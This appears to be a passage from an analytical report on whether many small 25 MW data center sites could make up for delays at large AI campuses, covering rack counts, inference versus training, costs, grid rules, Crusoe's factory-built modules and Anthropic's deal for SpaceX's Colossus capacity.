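Manufacturers are trying to do more of this work in factories. In March, Crusoe (2026) said it could deliver its Spark modules, small data centers that arrive by truck, in as little as three months. In October, Nvidia introduced the DSX POD, a containerized data center with seven AI racks and their cooling, power and network equipment. Nvidia says the POD will cut deployment on a prepared site from about six months to two weeks (ServerNews, *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода*, 2026). But deliveries don't start until early 2027 (郑, *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间*, 2026), so the two-week figure is a projection. It also excludes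 site preparation.

| Work | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a 50 MW data center | 18 months | JLL's worldwide average |
| Get data center equipment | 33 weeks worldwide, 42 weeks in the US | JLL's averages |
| Fill a 103 MW building at Abilene with computers | About 3 months from the first racks | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Deliver Spark modules | As little as 3 months | Crusoe's claim |
| Set up a DSX POD on a prepared site | As little as 2 weeks | Nvidia's projection |

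A data hall that already has power and suitable cooling could therefore be running about three months after the chips arrive. If the owner first has to order cooling equipment, the wait is closer to a year. A lease signed in September 2026 would start supplying computing between December 2026 and autumn 2027.

Small projects can be late too. JLL found that 57% of data center projects had construction delays of at least three months in 2025, even though developers ordered some materials up to two years ahead. Nebius's 50 MW building in New Jersey was four or five months late.

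### What fits in 25 MW

Nvidia's current large AI rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips and 36 Vera processors, according to Newsom, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD*. Suppose each rack draws 200 kW. Storage, network switches and other computing equipment add 14%, the allowance Epoch AI uses, which brings the total to 228 kW per rack. Then:

number of racks = facility power ÷ cooling and electrical overhead ÷ 228 kW

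The answer depends on whether "25 MW" means facility power or IT power, which the reports on the search for sites left unclear.

| Meaning of 25 MW | Power for computing | Racks | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power, with overhead of 1.4 | 17.9 MW | 78 | 5,616 |
| Facility power, with overhead of 1.25 | 20 MW | 87 | 6,264 |
| IT power | 25 MW | 109 | 7,848 |

The middle estimate of 87 racks depends on an assumed rack power, and would fall to 76 at 230 kW per rack. A site with 87 racks has about as many racks as 12 DSX PODs. Forty such sites would draw 1 GW and hold about 250,000 chips.

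The number of chips at a site is a poor guide to how much work it can do. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of power, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. At that ratio, a 25 MW site would hold about 18,000 chips, three times as many as in the example, but they would be older and less powerful.

The newest chips can make a small site much more useful. Nvidia cites a CoreWeave test in which Vera Rubin chips did ten times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell chips when running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. If that held for ChatGPT, a site with 20 MW for computing could answer as many requests as two of Abilene's buildings. But the test covered only one model, and Nvidia had an incentive to publicize a favorable result. Campuses that open late will probably get the new chips too, so small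 sites would have this advantage only over buildings with older chips.

### Why inference splits more easily than training

Even a very large model fits in one or a few racks, so a site with 87 racks can run many copies. Each copy can answer requests without exchanging data with copies elsewhere. If one site fails, software can send its users to another with spare capacity.

A data center's distance from its users matters little for most requests. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a site 2,000 km away adds about 20 milliseconds to the round trip, while a chatbot usually takes seconds to finish an answer. Google has routed requests among American and European clusters with less than 1% overhead, according to *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026).

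Training one large model is harder to divide because the chips must constantly combine their results. In a common method, groups of chips process different examples, average their proposed changes to the model, and then start the next step. For a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the changes total about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection carrying 25 gigabits per second needs about 20 seconds to send them. If the computation in each step takes four seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, each exchange over the same connection would take more than 20 minutes.

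The sites can exchange results less often. If they did so every 500 steps in the smaller example, they would compute for 2,000 seconds and communicate for 20, adding only 1% to the computing time. But the copies of the model may drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

Lorica describes two recent attempts to train one model across separate sites. The company Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters at sites in the United States and Asia over a 25-gigabit connection, and reported slightly better results than its baseline. An experiment across three supercomputers produced a worse model than training in one place. The two attempts used different models and methods, so they don't show whether the approach would work for a leading company's largest models.

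Meta has taken a more conventional approach at its Prometheus supercluster, connecting the buildings with a network that spans more than 100 km. The network relies on extremely fast dedicated links, which a company leasing a spare hall in Norway and another in Britain would not have.

Small sites can still help with training indirectly. If OpenAI moved some ChatGPT requests from a large campus to a 25 MW site, it could use the freed chips on the campus for training. This would ease the shortage that Greg Brockman described, but it works only while the campus has inference work to move.

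### JLL's forecast

The growth of inference is the main long-term argument for small sites. JLL expects the world's data center capacity to rise from 103 GW in 2025 to 200 GW in 2030. Together with its forecast of how that capacity will be used, this implies that inference would grow about eightfold, from about 9 GW to 74 GW, while training would nearly double, from about 14 GW to 26 GW.

The forecast is less firm than some coverage suggests. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, a shorter version on the firm's website, says inference "could" overtake training in 2027 and the growth depends on applications that "don't yet exist at scale". 李 attributes the 2027 forecast to Structure Research in one passage and the same numbers to JLL in another, but the numbers are JLL's, so the two passages aren't independent support.

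Brannin McBee, chief development officer of the cloud company CoreWeave, said in the fall of 2025 that about half of its data centers' work was inference and the rest training, and that inference's share could rise to 85% in five years, according to Forbes' *From Gigawatts To Grab-And-Go* (2026). JLL's forecast for 2030 works out to 74% inference.

But more inference doesn't necessarily mean more small sites. JLL expects 80% of the world's inference to run in fewer than 50 clusters at first, because large cloud companies can run it more cheaply in central locations. If that was true of the 9 GW in 2025, the average cluster had about 150 MW, six times as much as a 25 MW site. JLL expects more regional centers from 2027. For now, its forecast is stronger evidence that small sites can do useful work than that they are the cheapest place to do it.

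### Seven sites or forty

Multiplying capacity by time makes it possible to compare a delayed campus with smaller sites. A 1 GW campus that opens three months late loses 3,000 megawatt-months. A 25 MW site running for 18 months supplies 450 megawatt-months, so seven such sites would supply 3,150, slightly more than the campus lost.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many small sites would make up for the delays at OpenAI's campuses. All figures in the table are for facility power and are based on each small site running for 18 months.

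| Delay | Megawatt-months lost | 25 MW sites to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, three months late | 3,000 | 7 |
| Abilene, Buildings 5–8, measured from mid-2026 | About 1,500–1,900 | 4–5 |
| Port Washington, first 310 MW six months late | 1,860 | 5 |
| Project Jupiter, all 2.45 GW one year late | 29,400 | 66 |

The Abilene row uses Epoch AI's estimate that Buildings 7 and 8 started in November. The last row overstates the likely loss because a campus of that size would open in stages and some of the fuel cells may be spares.

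Seven sites supply only 175 MW at any moment, so the company is still 825 MW short during the three months when the 1 GW campus is delayed. It would need 40 sites to have the full gigawatt on time. The seven sites make up the rest of the shortfall only over the following 15 months, when the campus is open and the company may need extra capacity less.

How much a delay in computing capacity matters depends on the work. A company can postpone some research and partly make up for a shortage in 2026 with extra computing in 2027, but it can't answer a customer's request a year late. Small sites are suited to inference, which is also the work that most needs capacity on time.

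The sites would also have to open while capacity is short. Abilene's last buildings were probably running by early December 2026, before most sites leased in September could have started, so the September search can do little to make up for the delay at Abilene. It is more useful for the shortages expected in 2027 and 2028 from Port Washington, Project Jupiter and perhaps Monarch.

### Costs and staff

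JLL forecasts an average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, plus up to $25 million per megawatt for an AI tenant's computers and other equipment. At those rates, a new 25 MW site would cost about $280 million to build and up to $625 million to equip. JLL's average is for a 50 MW building with air cooling, and liquid cooling adds 10%.

A smaller building probably costs more per megawatt because some costs hardly shrink with size. If a site needs four chillers and keeps one spare, the spare adds 25%, whereas a campus with 100 chillers might manage with five spares, or 5%. Staffing is similar. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of at least four people, so forty sites with one guard and one technician always on duty would need about 340 people. A 1 GW campus needs more than one of each on duty at a time, but surely far fewer than forty.

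Security also gets harder, because a copy of an unreleased model is extremely valuable and each site that runs the model is another place where someone could steal it. An AI company might respond by running only its older or smaller models at some sites, which would limit what those sites could do.

Still, a high rent shouldn't deter a company short of computing. Data centers of 1–20 MW in the Americas rented for about $158 per kilowatt per month in 2025, according to JLL, or roughly $4 million a month for 25 MW. Anthropic's contract with Nscale works out to about $1.4 million per megawatt per month, including chips. At that price, 25 MW of computing costs $34 million a month, so doubling the building's rent would add only about 12% to that.

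The length of the lease may matter more. Landlords usually prefer tenants who stay for years, while the gap a small site is meant to fill may last only months. A company whose needs keep growing could keep using the site afterward. If its growth slowed, it would be paying for scattered 25 MW sites when its campuses could supply the same capacity more cheaply.

### Local grids and utility rules

Even small sites can overload a local grid. Lorica cites a simulation for San Francisco in which two AI sites totaling 11 MW exceeded a transformer's capacity. In another model, a 25 MW site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. The sites were hypothetical, but the results show why a region with plenty of electricity may still have none available at a particular address.

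A site like the one near Houston might still work if the company can use less grid power on hot afternoons, either by sending requests to other sites or by running on batteries. California's grid operator has proposed faster connections for customers who agree to such reductions. But the company would still pay the full cost of any chips it left idle on those afternoons.

Small sites can also fall under the rules for large customers. An analysis of 55 utility pricing plans found that half set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less, according to Lorica. A rule approved in October for parts of the eastern United States treats related facilities within a mile of each other as one when their total demand reaches 50 MW. If a company put two 25 MW sites side by side, they would therefore count as one.

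Splitting a gigawatt across forty sites also means dealing with forty sets of neighbors. Each site may need backup generators, an air permit and noise controls, and opponents could delay any of them. But no single refusal would stop the whole gigawatt, while a refused power line can delay an entire campus.

Political limits on new data centers may make existing buildings more valuable. Lorica notes that the governor-elect of Texas has promised to pause approvals of new data centers. Depending on its terms, the pause could exempt sites that already have approval and power, and companies looking for capacity in Texas would then compete for those sites.

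### Crusoe's factory-built modules

Crusoe, which built Abilene, is the best-known developer to invest in small sites. On September 17, 2026, it announced raising $3.9 billion at a $30.9 billion valuation. It is putting the money into Spark modules, which it builds in its own factories and ships to places with spare power (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*). Crusoe says this cuts on-site construction from years to weeks.

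Each of Crusoe's Spark modules is slightly larger than a shipping container and has about 1 MW of capacity, so a 25 MW site would need about 25. Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, argued in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that inference doesn't need a campus like the one his company built in Texas. He called using such a large site for it "a bit of overkill", according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). Crusoe expects to run most of its own cloud computing in Spark modules, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026).

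Factory production has advantages. Crusoe can build the modules while a customer is still looking for a site, and the same workers can repeat a job without moving to a remote town. If a site loses its power contract, Crusoe can move the modules elsewhere. Cavness (2026), in *Going big (and small) in AI infrastructure*, adds that the company can adapt the design to particular chips. Cavness is Crusoe's president, and his article announced the new factory.

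Crusoe's output was small at first. In March, it told Forbes that it hoped to make 100 modules a year, enough for four 25 MW sites. By September, Lochmiller was talking of "eventually" making up to 1 GW a year, enough for 40 such sites. Crusoe had expected to finish the first modules from its new factory between July and September 2026. Earlier modules were already running in Reno, Nevada, powered by solar panels and used car batteries.

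Cooling is another limit. The existing Spark modules are air-cooled, so they can't hold the densest new racks. Crusoe planned to introduce a liquid-cooled version in the second half of 2026. The modules also don't create spare power. Whether they avoid months of planning and negotiations with residents, as ServerNews suggests, depends on the site, because twenty-five modules with backup generators may still need permits and the neighbors' cooperation.

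Crusoe is still pursuing large campuses. Lochmiller said it had more than 6 GW under contract, including four projects in Texas and Missouri besides Abilene. Cavness called the plan a "barbell strategy", with very large projects at one end and very small ones at the other. Crusoe rents out its modules' computing capacity mostly through its own cloud, so OpenAI or Anthropic could use it without leasing a building. None of the reports on Crusoe's expansion names either company as a Spark customer.

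### Renting Colossus

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 as a much larger stopgap. Its 300 MW, equal to 12 sites of 25 MW, was due to become available within the month. The capacity was all in one place, with the chips already installed.

SpaceX had the space because its AI model, Grok, had too few users to fill a data center built in 2024 to train it. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the data center's mix of chip types also made it a poor place to train Grok, so Anthropic is using it for inference. Faster chips have to wait for slower ones when they train a model together, but not when they answer separate requests.

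On May 20, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown announced that the company would also add Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for both sites through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted by Willison (2026). The 35 full payments total about $44 billion, which is consistent with the $45 billion that Semafor reported.

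If Anthropic were getting only the 300 MW at Colossus 1, it would be paying $4.2 million per megawatt per month, three times the price in its Nscale contract. The two prices would match if Colossus 2 supplied another 620 MW. If it supplied less, Anthropic would be paying more per megawatt than under the Nscale contract, presumably to get the computers a year and a half before Nscale's building is due.

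The SpaceX capacity is also less secure than a long lease, because either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave once its own campuses open, but SpaceX could also take the computers back if Grok became popular or another customer offered more. A small site on a ten-year lease would take longer to start, but Anthropic would be less likely to lose it.

### Other stopgaps

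Anthropic has kept adding capacity elsewhere. 李 reported on September 16 that the company had signed its first lease for a data center in Australia. Anthropic is also reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators totaling 1.7 GW, according to Lorica. Their locations are undisclosed. The generators could power 68 sites of 25 MW, though Anthropic is more likely to use them to open larger sites before the grid is ready.

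OpenAI depends more on neoclouds. By January 2026, JLL had counted $32 billion of publicly disclosed deals between OpenAI and neoclouds. At the price Anthropic agreed with Nscale, that would pay for about 390 MW over five years, or nearly 16 sites of 25 MW. OpenAI may also use some of Cerebras's planned Nordic capacity. Using a cloud company spares OpenAI from finding and equipping buildings, but the cloud company faces the same shortage of power.

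If Anthropic leased ten 20–30 MW sites, it would take up about a fifth of the estimated vacant capacity worldwide and still gain less than it got from Colossus 1 alone. Over 18 months, the ten sites would supply 4,500 megawatt-months, more than enough to offset the loss at Abilene or the expected loss at Port Washington. If all of Project Jupiter were a year late, they would cover only about 15% of the loss.

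OpenAI and Anthropic could probably add at most a few sites each this way by the end of 2027, totaling perhaps 100 to 250 MW. Both companies could use far more, but they are limited by the supply of suitable halls with spare power. If factory-built modules reach the volumes Crusoe hopes for, buildings will matter less, but each module will still need a megawatt of spare power.
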